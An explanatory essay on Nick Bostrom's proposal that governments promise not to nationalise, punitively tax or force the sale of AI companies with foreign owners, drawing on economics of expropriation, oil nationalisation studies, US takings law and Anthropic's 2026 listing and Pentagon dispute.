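# Government commitments not to nationalise, punitively tax or force the sale of AI companies with foreign owners

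## What would a government promise, and who proposed it?

A company's host government (the government of the country where it is legally based) can nationalise it, tax it, or order some of its shareholders to sell. Foreign shareholders have little say in how the government uses this power because they cannot vote in its elections. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for the book *Superintelligence*, proposed that the host governments of leading AI companies give up part of this power in advance. People and governments elsewhere could then buy shares in the companies with some confidence of keeping them.

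*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is mostly about the United States. It gives three examples of what the US government could promise an AI company: not to nationalise it, not to impose special punitive taxes on it, and not to force its foreign shareholders to sell their shares.

To nationalise a company is to put it under state ownership. Congress might, for instance, pass a law transferring every share in an AI company to the Treasury at the last market price. Nationalisation is a form of expropriation, which means a government taking private property, with or without payment. In the United States the owners would already have a right to payment, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when government takes private property for public use. But the clause does not otherwise limit what the government can take, as Porcaro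 notes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026), and that includes company stock. Bostrom's promise would go further than the clause by letting investors who bought shares for a stake in whatever advanced AI produces keep that stake, rather than only guaranteeing them payment for it.

The promise would need to specify how large a state shareholding counts as nationalisation. Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still control the board. Bostrom's model lets the host government buy some of an AI company's stock as a form of support, but the paper does not set a threshold.

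The second promise is not to tax AI companies punitively. A 90 percent levy on the profits of any company that trains models above a certain size would break it if only two companies in the country did so. Ordinary corporation tax would not, and Bostrom counts on ordinary taxes to spread some of the gains from AI to people who own no shares. The paper words the promise both as no "special punitive taxes" and as no "confiscatory taxes". These differ, since a small surcharge on AI companies would be special but not confiscatory, and a crushing tax on every corporation in the country would be the reverse. A punitive tax in the full sense singles out particular companies or owners and is heavy enough to work like a seizure. Bostrom doesn't say what rate would make a tax punitive.

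Forced divestment is a government order that certain owners sell their shares or assets. For example, the US government might give an Abu Dhabi fund 180 days to sell its shares in an American AI company to American buyers. The fund would probably get a poor price because buyers would know it had to sell. A promise not to force divestment protects only foreign owners, since the company carries on as before and its domestic shareholders might even gain by buying the shares cheaply.

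### The open global investment model

The three promises are part of a larger scheme that Bostrom calls the open global investment (OGI) model. Under this model, companies open to investors from all over the world would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and the host government would set the rules. Bostrom offers this as an alternative to a national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to joint projects between states like CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built an early satellite network. The model is attractive partly because company law and property rights already exist and most people understand them, while a new international body might take years to set up. Wide ownership is also meant to reduce rivalry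 between states, since a country with shares in the leading company has somewhat less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

The model comes in two versions. OGI-N has several companies and looks much like today's industry, with stronger assurances for investors. In OGI-1, the host government would help a single company pull ahead, for example through subsidies, freedom from antitrust law and rules that keep advanced chips from its competitors. Bostrom does not favour either version. The choice affects the promises because a government that had helped one company in this way would have given it much of its value, and could more easily argue that the public should have that value back.

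Bostrom's fullest example is a publicly traded American company with three classes of share. All three carry a claim on profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000 (the numbers are illustrative). Anyone in the world might buy Class A shares. Class B and C shares could go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares set aside for founders. Foreign governments could also buy shares, and Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals of the United States to do so, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. He accepts that investors from countries under sanctions would need special waivers.

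The paper suggests making the promises believable through informal pledges, lobbying by the companies, protection in law and treaties, and spreading data centres and other assets across several countries. It also suggests technical measures, such as remote switches that foreign governments could use to stop the hardware, and share ownership among political and economic elites, who would then have their own money at stake.

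The host government would keep its power to regulate. It could forbid the sale of a product it thought unsafe, insist on vetting technical staff to guard against espionage, and stop work on more advanced models until the company met its safety standards. This leaves a large gap in the protection, because a long enough halt could cost shareholders as much as a seizure. Lawyers call it indirect expropriation when a government's measures leave owners with legal title but destroy most of the value of their property or their control over it. Bostrom acknowledges that investors "may reasonably worry" about something of this kind, but none of the three promises rules it out.

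A government could keep every one of Bostrom's promises and still put an AI company under the kinds of pressure that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has recently faced or warned of. In June 2026 Anthropic was sending senior technical staff to Washington to argue against a US export control, according to Fortune (2026), while the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use. Four months later Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public, warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

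### Profits, votes and kinds of owner

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's profits, which the owner collects as dividends or through a higher share price, and a vote on matters such as who sits on the board. Technology companies often separate the two. According to Porcaro, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock and controls 61 percent of its votes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of share with equal economic rights, carrying ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. At OpenAI a nonprofit holds 26 percent of the stock and appoints the whole board.

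Anthropic has gone further than any of them. Its filing created five classes of common stock and offered the public only one (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Four of the classes determine who profits and who makes decisions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) sets out most of the terms from the final prospectus, and Porcaro describes the trust's share.

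| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, between all of them |
| N | Amazon, Google and other corporate investors | Same as Class A | None on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |

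The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders alone decide those three. The trust, a separate body whose trustees choose their own successors, elects the other four directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Either way, the public cannot gain control. An investor who bought 1 percent of all Class A shares would have about half a percent of the general vote, and a single share with no claim on profits could outvote that investor on every ballot.

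The promises would therefore mainly protect foreign owners' money, and would not directly protect their votes. Bostrom describes how the United States already limits foreign influence over its defence contractors, in some cases by restricting foreign investors' voting rights and access to information. A government could do the same at an AI company, taking away foreign shareholders' votes but leaving their profits, without nationalising the company, taxing it or forcing anyone to sell.

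The kind of owner also matters. Private investors range from individuals to pension funds and companies, and they usually want a return. A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's money, often savings from oil or from foreign reserves. It may operate much like a private fund, but the public bears its losses. GIC (2026), for example, describes itself as the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves. A state can also own shares directly, through a ministry or a state company, and may then want influence or information as much as profit. These categories can overlap. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 created MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). A US official could see shares held by MGX as a financial investment or as a way for a foreign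 government to gain influence.

### How much foreign investors already own

When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were private. He thought that large investors from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate to buy stakes in the private companies, and that everyone else could get diluted exposure through listed companies that had invested in them, such as Japan's SoftBank. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has long owned small stakes in thousands of listed companies, including Alphabet and Meta.

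State investors from Asia and the Gulf have since put money directly into the private companies, and Anthropic's funding rounds show how quickly. The Qatar Investment Authority and GIC both joined a $13 billion round in 2025, when the Qatari fund was Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer, according to EnterpriseAM. In February 2026, GIC and MGX were among the co-leads of a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX had negotiated to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. GIC co-led again, and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, joined as what TechNode Global called a significant investor. The Qatari fund also invested again, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic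 in $65bln funding round*, and MGX added to its stake. By then MGX also owned shares in OpenAI and xAI, so one foreign state had an interest in three of the leading American developers.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It sold 980 million Class A shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). It also sold $26 billion in Class N shares privately to seven companies, six of them American and the seventh TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker.

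GIC's holding is the one with a reported size. The fund had invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is about 1 percent of the company. The big outside shareholders are American. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, before a small dilution from extra shares. Bostrom's limit of 20 percent for each country would be about $300 billion at the same valuation, twenty times what GIC holds. Foreign ownership has therefore become ordinary at Anthropic without any of the special assurances the OGI model calls for, though it remains far below what the model would allow.

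### Statements of support and binding undertakings

No government is known to have made all three promises to an AI company or its foreign owners. A single promise is harder to rule out, because it could be in an unpublished contract or tax agreement. In the United States, the Takings Clause covers AI companies along with everyone else, but it only requires the government to pay for what it takes.

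If a president told an investment summit that foreign investment in American AI was welcome and safe, share prices might rise, but a shareholder who later lost everything could not sue over the speech. A binding promise gives someone other than the government a legal remedy if it is broken. Under a contract, the company can sue for damages. A statute gives owners a rule that judges will apply while it remains in force, and a treaty gives other states, and sometimes their investors, a claim. Even a binding promise may not be a credible commitment, which is one that others can believe because the government either cannot break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so.

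Bostrom wants leaders of the host government to state their support when the company starts and repeat it from time to time. Ideally, laws and treaties would contain the same commitments, though he says informal pledges "would be better than nothing". The paper's example of such a pledge rules out confiscatory taxes and nationalisation but leaves out forced divestment, the one danger of the three that only foreign owners face.

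## Why would foreign owners need a promise, and why is it hard to believe?

A foreign fund that buys shares in an American AI company pays at once and collects its return over many years. During that time the US government could take the shares, tax away the profits or order the fund to sell, so the fund has good reason to want a promise that it won't. Such a promise is hard to believe because the government gains most from it before the fund invests and has less reason to keep it afterwards.

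### Why a sincere promise may not last

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making today may be worth breaking once others have relied on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people build anyway, the government's best course is to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. The same problem arises with patents. Once a product has been invented, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to develop anything.

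Foreign investment in AI has a similar structure. Suppose a foreign fund is deciding whether to put $10 billion into an American AI company, and the United States would gain $3 billion in taxes and wages from the investment. Once the money has arrived, the government could gain another $10 billion by taking the fund's shares, so taking them would look better than leaving them alone. The fund can foresee this, so it keeps its money at home and the United States never gets the $3 billion.

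Kydland and Prescott express the difficulty in a two-period model. In the first period, investors make a decision x₁ based partly on the policy π₂ they expect in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ can no longer change x₁, so it treats x₁ as fixed and ignores the effect that π₂ had on it through investors' expectations. Unless that effect is zero or makes no difference to the outcome, a government that does what is best at each moment ends up worse off than one that committed to a policy at the start.

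The government in this model wants what the public wants and considers the whole future. So an investor could believe that a president sincerely meant to protect foreign shareholders and still expect a seizure later.

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described a version of this problem in mining and oil, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a mine opens, the government needs a foreign company's money and skill, so it offers good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take it away, so the government can demand more. Rich democracies do this too. Thomas and Worrall (1990) note in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982.

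It is less certain that the bargain works this way outside mining and oil. A foreign company keeps some leverage if the host country still needs something from it, such as new technology or spare parts. Thomas and Worrall cite research on the Mexican car industry, where local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied on their behalf. Companies can also hold money back. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme. When the project resumed, the company invested in six stages so that it could check the terms before each one.

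An AI company has leverage of this kind, because its models soon go out of date and a government that seized it would need the researchers to stay. Its foreign shareholders have much less. A foreign oil company brings engineers and equipment, whereas Singapore's GIC brings Anthropic only money. Anthropic could carry on as usual the day after the US government made every foreign shareholder sell. Foreign investors' main leverage is that they can refuse to invest again, which would matter less if Anthropic could pay for its data centres out of profits instead of raising money.

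### What the risk costs an investor

An investor who cares only about money can put a price on the danger. Suppose a share will pay a dividend D next year, the dividend will grow at a rate g, and investors require a yearly return r. With no risk of seizure, the share is worth D/(r − g). Now suppose there is a chance h each year that the government will seize the share and pay its owner a fraction c of its value. The owner can expect to lose h(1 − c) of the value each year on average, and the price falls just as it would if investors required that much more return:

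value = D / (r − g + h(1 − c))

A share with a $1 dividend, a required return of 10 percent and growth of 6 percent is worth $25 if there is no risk of seizure. A 2 percent yearly chance of seizure without compensation lowers that to about $16.70. If the government would pay half the share's value, the share is worth $20. If it would pay the full value, the chance of seizure does not affect the price, so the US rules on compensation matter a great deal to investors.

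The host country also bears some of this cost. At $16.70 a share, a company has to sell about 50% more shares than at $25 to raise the same amount. If investors fully believed the government's promise, the price difference would disappear.

The same risk lowers the value of a company's shares more when investors expect it to grow quickly, because more of that value comes from profits in distant years, when a seizure may already have happened. If growth were 2 percent, a 2 percent yearly chance of seizure without compensation would reduce the share's value by a fifth, from $12.50 to $10. At 8 percent growth, it would halve the value, from $50 to $25. Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for profits they expect far in the future, so even a small risk of seizure could greatly reduce the share price.

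A yearly chance of 2 percent is high by historical standards. Between 1960 and 1976, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up their investments, according to figures that Thomas and Worrall cite. Those firms accounted for 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned business assets in those countries, or about a quarter of a percent a year. Another estimate is that governments took nearly 20 percent of all assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, or a little over 1 percent a year, though Cuba accounts for most of that. Neither figure is an estimate for the United States today.

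### What foreign states want

A state that buys shares may want access to the most capable AI systems as well as a return and some influence, or it may want enough assurance about the technology that it does not have to race to build its own. Money cannot replace that access or assurance. If the US government bought out MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, at the full market price, c would equal 1 in the formula and MGX's loss would be zero, but the United Arab Emirates would no longer have its stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

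The three promises would do little to protect a foreign state's access to AI, since the United States could keep all of them and still forbid its companies to sell their best models abroad. Bostrom expects that rivals such as China might therefore build their own systems even if they were fairly confident that the United States would respect their shares. He thinks foreign ownership on its present scale is "certainly not enough" to make them stop, though it might make them hurry a little less. Even that effect requires the promise to be believable before the race is over, because a state that expects to lose its shares at the critical moment has as much reason to race as one that never owned any.

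### When a government would keep its word

Governments often leave foreign property alone, even where no court could make them. Thomas and Worrall explain this with a model in which a foreign company invests each year and the host government then decides how much of the output to take. If both knew which year would be the last, the government would take everything that year, so the company would not invest then. The government has a reason to hold back only if it always has future income to lose. It keeps its word when what it receives this year, plus the discounted value of what it expects in later years, is at least as much as it could get by taking everything now.

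A simplified version of this condition is useful for AI companies. Let G be the one-time gain from a seizure, and let L be what the government loses each year afterwards because people no longer trust it. This could include investment that never arrives, higher interest on its debt and lost trade. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar next year, so δ = 0.95 means that the government counts next year's dollar as 95 cents. If the losses begin next year and never stop, they add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which equals δL/(1 − δ). The government keeps its promise as long as

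G ≤ δL / (1 − δ)

At δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19 times L. Suppose an AI company is worth $1.75 trillion, somewhat more than Anthropic was at its listing price. Taking it without payment would leave the government worse off only if the lost trust cost more than about $92 billion a year. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Case | One-time gain (G) | Discount factor (δ) | Yearly loss needed to deter seizure (L) |
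|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company, no payment | $1.75 trillion | 0.95 | $92 billion |
| Owners receive half the value | $875 billion | 0.95 | $46 billion |
| Only foreign owners' shares, at 20% of the company | $350 billion | 0.95 | $18 billion |
| Investors forgive after ten years | $1.75 trillion | 0.95 | $230 billion |
| Government cares less about the future | $1.75 trillion | 0.80 | $438 billion |
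| Company becomes ten times as valuable | $17.5 trillion | 0.95 | $921 billion |

A country as large as the United States could lose $92 billion a year. The US government owes more than $30 trillion, so a rise of 0.3 percentage points in its interest rate would eventually cost it about $90 billion a year. A seizure could also destroy some of what the government hoped to gain. If researchers resigned and half the company's value went with them, G would fall by half.

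It is harder to know whether the loss of trust would happen. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, describe two ways it might. Investors could boycott a government that had broken its word, but those who lost nothing in the seizure would be tempted by the profitable deals a boycott leaves undone. Alternatively, each investor might decide that the government was likely to seize assets again and stay away to protect itself. This requires no agreement among investors, but it depends on what they conclude from the seizure. If the US government took over an AI company and cited national security, the foreign owners of American hotels and farmland might well decide that they were safe. L would then be small, because only investors in AI and a few similar industries would have lost trust.

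Other governments could impose their own punishment, though this has sometimes backfired. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that expropriated American property and did not settle its obligations within six months. According to Thomas and Worrall, the United States invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka (then Ceylon), which had nationalised the oil distribution facilities of three American companies. Once the aid was suspended, the threat of losing it no longer deterred the Sri Lankan government, which went on to nationalise almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities.

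### How advanced AI changes the incentives

Bostrom thinks AI companies may be more exposed to seizure than defence contractors, which also matter to national security. A defence contractor can win politicians' support by spreading factories, and therefore jobs, across many congressional districts. An AI company employs few people relative to its value, and the public may blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere. If it also made enormous profits, or if the armed forces came to depend on it, taking it over would be both lucrative and popular. All of this raises G in the formula.

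Advanced AI might also reduce L. Much of the harm from lost trust comes from needing foreigners later, as investors, suppliers or allies. A country whose AI could do most intellectual work might need less foreign money and expertise, and other states would find it hard to retaliate if AI gave that country a large military lead. Officials might even see the arrival of such systems as being like the last year in Thomas and Worrall's model, after which foreign investors' goodwill would hardly matter. Investors who expected this would have reason to sell before the systems arrived.

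The cost might not fall so far, because American AI companies buy their most advanced chips from Taiwan and sell to customers all over the world, and other governments could interfere with both. The gain might also be worth less to a government than its size suggests. Tomz and Wright point out that a government's temptation to seize a business depends on how much it needs the money. A government that values an extra dollar about equally in good and bad times will be most tempted in a boom, when profits are highest. One that is desperate for money in recessions may seize the business then. A government already collecting huge tax revenues from AI might have little use for more. But Bostrom notes that people also want things that depend on having more than others, and greater wealth doesn't satisfy that kind of want. A government worried about its position relative to China could want control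 of the company even if it didn't need the profits.

On balance, G seems more likely to rise, since a more valuable company is almost by definition worth more to take. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the government is likewise most tempted in years of high output, and the company must offer it more in later years to deter it. In practice, this could mean a contract that gives the public a growing share of any windfall.

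### Evidence from oil

Oil offers the best historical test of these ideas, because its price changes for reasons that most individual governments do not control. If temptation matters, governments will seize more oil companies when the price is high. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), which covers nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006, found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

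The three economists wrote in a VoxEU article that an earlier version of their study covered 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were very high. Nationalisation almost disappeared when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned with high prices in the 2000s. Guriev and his co-authors measured the strength of institutions by the constraints on a country's leader and by its level of democracy, and got similar results with both. They also compared each country with itself over time, so fixed differences between countries, such as geography, cannot alone explain the result.

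A government may seize a company even though it could tax it more as the price rose and leave the more efficient private owner in charge. According to the VoxEU article, this is because the government is both a party to the tax agreement and its enforcer, so the company cannot rely on the agreement either. Some governments have also used regulation to force a sale. In December 2006 Shell had to sell a stake of 50 percent plus one share in a Russian oil field to the state gas company Gazprom, after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence.

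Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, estimates the size of the effects using data on 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. The study counts a nationalisation when a government sets up an oil company in which it owns a majority, whereas Guriev and colleagues count expropriations. In Mahdavi's statistical model, a typical country's chance of nationalising in a given year rises from about 1 percent at an average oil price to about 4 percent at an extremely high price, three standard deviations above the average. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy lowers the chance from 3 percent to less than 1 percent, although Mahdavi describes the evidence for this effect as weak to modest.

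Governments were also more likely to nationalise in the year or so after other countries had done it. Mahdavi's explanation is that the first governments to act made retaliation against the next ones less likely. Resentment over how profits were split may also matter. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, when prices were low, after Britain had consistently earned more from Iranian oil than Iran did for two decades. Saudi Arabia, which split the profits almost equally with the United States, waited until 1974.

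For investors in American AI companies, the results on institutions are mildly reassuring. The model's estimate of the probability of nationalisation in the United States reached 10 percent in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and the government still did not nationalise the industry. But democracy does not fully protect investors, since Mahdavi counts Canada as having nationalised in 1975, when it created Petro-Canada. The results on prices are less comforting, because a sudden rise in AI profits would resemble an oil boom. The comparison is limited because many of the oil cases involved foreign companies operating in poorer countries, whereas the leading AI companies are American and only partly foreign-owned. Mahdavi also cautions that the study cannot establish cause and effect with confidence.

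### Whether demand for US bonds shows trust

One critic of the OGI model objected that under President Trump the US government could no longer credibly guarantee anything, so foreign governments would not rely on its promises. Bostrom replied that this was an overstatement, because international investors still wanted American assets and the yield on 30-year US government bonds was not very high by historical standards, though it had risen since 2020. (Investors demand a higher yield when they think a bond is riskier.) He thought people might stop trusting other American commitments but still trust the country to pay its debts and respect property. That would support his idea of basing AI governance on share ownership instead of a new international agreement.

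The bond market is evidence that some investors trust the US government, but it is weaker evidence about AI shares, because a government has different reasons to default on a bond than to seize a company. The government owes a fixed amount on a bond, so it is most tempted to default when it is short of money. It can be tempted to seize a company during a boom, when the shares pay more. An AI boom that filled the Treasury could therefore make US bonds safer while making AI shares riskier.

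Default and expropriation also seem historically to be fairly separate risks. Tomz and Wright compared the two across much of the twentieth century and found that they came in alternating waves, so many governments evidently kept paying their bondholders while seizing foreign companies. If breaking one kind of promise ruined a government's reputation for keeping all the others, a government that had decided to default would have had little reason not to expropriate as well, and the waves should have coincided.

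A default would also hurt different people from a forced sale. Americans own a large share of US government bonds, so a default would hurt many voters. Nationalising a listed AI company without full payment would hurt American shareholders too, and they would probably resist it. An order that only foreign owners must sell would not harm those shareholders, and low bond yields provide very little evidence about the chance of such an order.

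Investors sometimes buy an asset without trusting the government behind it. A critic who owned American assets told Bostrom that he held them because he could not risk missing the gains if prices kept rising, and because he expected an American crash to spread to every other country. Foreign demand for AI shares is more relevant evidence than demand for bonds, and it was strong in 2026. But it doesn't prove trust either, because a low enough price makes a risky share worth buying. An investor might willingly pay $16.70 for the share in the earlier example while expecting a 2 percent chance each year of losing the whole investment.

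## How could the US government take over an AI company today?

How much a takeover would cost foreign shareholders depends on how the government went about it. If it took their shares, it would owe them roughly the market price. It would usually owe them nothing if it instead gave the company orders or drove away its customers, even though it might gain much of the same control.

### Seizing every share

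If Congress passed a law taking all of Anthropic's shares, the Takings Clause would require the seizure to be for "public use," but the Supreme Court reads those words broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it let a city take people's homes for a private development that the city hoped would create jobs. Control of a technology with military uses would almost certainly qualify as a public use.

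Courts usually set the owners' compensation at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time the government takes the property. For a listed company, the share price is the obvious starting point. At Anthropic's listing valuation, compensation would be about $1.5 trillion, or roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Porcaro notes that shareholders might sue for more, arguing that someone buying the whole company would have to pay a premium. But courts base compensation on what the owner has lost, so shareholders could not claim $10 trillion even if control of Anthropic were worth that much to the United States.

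The government's own actions can also lower the price. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that a government could not depress a property's value by threatening to take it and then pay the lower price. Shareholders have less protection if the price falls for another reason. If an export ban cut Anthropic's shares from $83 to $50 and the government seized the company a year later, owners would probably get something near $50 a share unless they could show that the ban was part of the plan to seize it.

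Foreign shareholders have the same right to payment as Americans, unless their country is at war with the United States. The Supreme Court established this in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), after the US government requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships. Foreigners can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large claims for compensation, only if their own country lets Americans sue its government.

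### Whether the president could act alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power to do it. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power but decided against it. A president who seized an AI company without a statute would face the same objection, though Porcaro expects the argument to depend partly on how extreme the emergency was.

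The steel case took eight weeks, and the owners got their mills back. An AI company might not recover so fully, because in eight weeks officials could copy its models and learn its research methods. A court could order them to delete everything, but would struggle to check that they had.

A president can move much faster when a statute already authorises the takeover. A 1916 law allowed the president to take possession of transport systems in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it to take control of the railways in December 1917. The railway companies kept their legal title and got their lines back in March 1920. Until then, the government paid each company a yearly sum equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917.

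That formula suited railways, which had steady earnings, but it would pay AI investors very little. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. At that rate, it would earn about $7 billion a year, or half a percent of the company's value, and a three-year average would be far lower because Anthropic used to be much smaller. The 1918 law that set the railways' payments let the president agree other terms with a company whose recent earnings were plainly unrepresentative, and owners could refuse the formula and sue. AI shareholders would surely sue. They could cite *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court held that the owners were due payment for the customers they lost as well as for the use of the building.

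### Buying control at a discount

In Porcaro's example of a company with one class of share, the government needs only 51 percent of the stock to gain control. The remaining owners might claim that the government had in effect taken their shares too. Porcaro thinks they would have a reasonable case if the government shut the company down, but a weaker one if it kept running the business much as before.

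The government could take control of Anthropic by taking two of its roughly 18 billion shares, the founders' Class F share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T share. Taking 51 percent of the ordinary shares would not be enough, because the Class F share can outvote all of them together.

Although neither share carries a claim on profits, Porcaro thinks a court would put a price on them because control of Anthropic has value. That price might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. The range of possible prices is enormous because neither share trades on a market. If a court valued control at 1 percent of the company, the government would pay $15 billion, and at 20 percent it would pay $300 billion. The money would go to the founders' company and the trust. Foreign investors would keep their shares and might get nothing, however much value those shares lost.

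Porcaro thinks Anthropic's investors would have a surprisingly weak claim if the government took over the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue its stated purpose even if that reduces profits, and its prospectus warned that the trust might act against the financial interests of other shareholders. But investors who accepted that risk agreed to let founders and trustees with a particular mission govern the company, which does not obviously mean they agreed to control by the US government, which might want the company to serve the armed forces at cost.

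A court could reject the plan for other reasons. Porcaro calls the approach fairly novel and expects some judicial scepticism. Judges might decide that taking the two shares amounted to taking the whole business, and order the government to compensate all its owners. They might also find that a general power to requisition property does not cover votes in a company. Even if the plan survived in court, engineers might leave. Porcaro considers such a seizure unlikely soon, but thinks that other AI companies whose control is separate from their ownership have the same weakness. OpenAI is probably one of them, because a nonprofit appoints its board.

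### Compulsory orders

The government came closer to taking control of Anthropic in February 2026, during a contract dispute. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

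On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

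The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. Owners keep their shares, and the company receives its usual price. If Anthropic willfully refused a valid order, its managers could face up to a year in prison. The act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953.

The act might not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, a supplier can refuse to provide something it does not sell, and Anthropic had never sold the military a version of Claude without the two restrictions. The government could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, since the restrictions existed only in the contract and the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. No judge had to settle the question, because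 Hegseth chose the other option.

### The supply-chain designation

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results.

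In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation went beyond the statute Hegseth had used. The government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Only days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and the day after it became final, one of his under secretaries told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to choose another supplier.

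Anthropic lost one of its claims, that Trump had no legal authority to order the whole government to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. So although *Youngstown* bars a president from seizing a company without a statute, he may still be able to tell every agency to stop buying from it, provided the order is not a punishment for speech.

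The other challenge went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

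The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The statute refers to someone who might "sabotage" or "manipulate" a system, which Anthropic said meant hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority decided the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce contract terms the department considered too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also fears that the department could use the law to coerce its suppliers.

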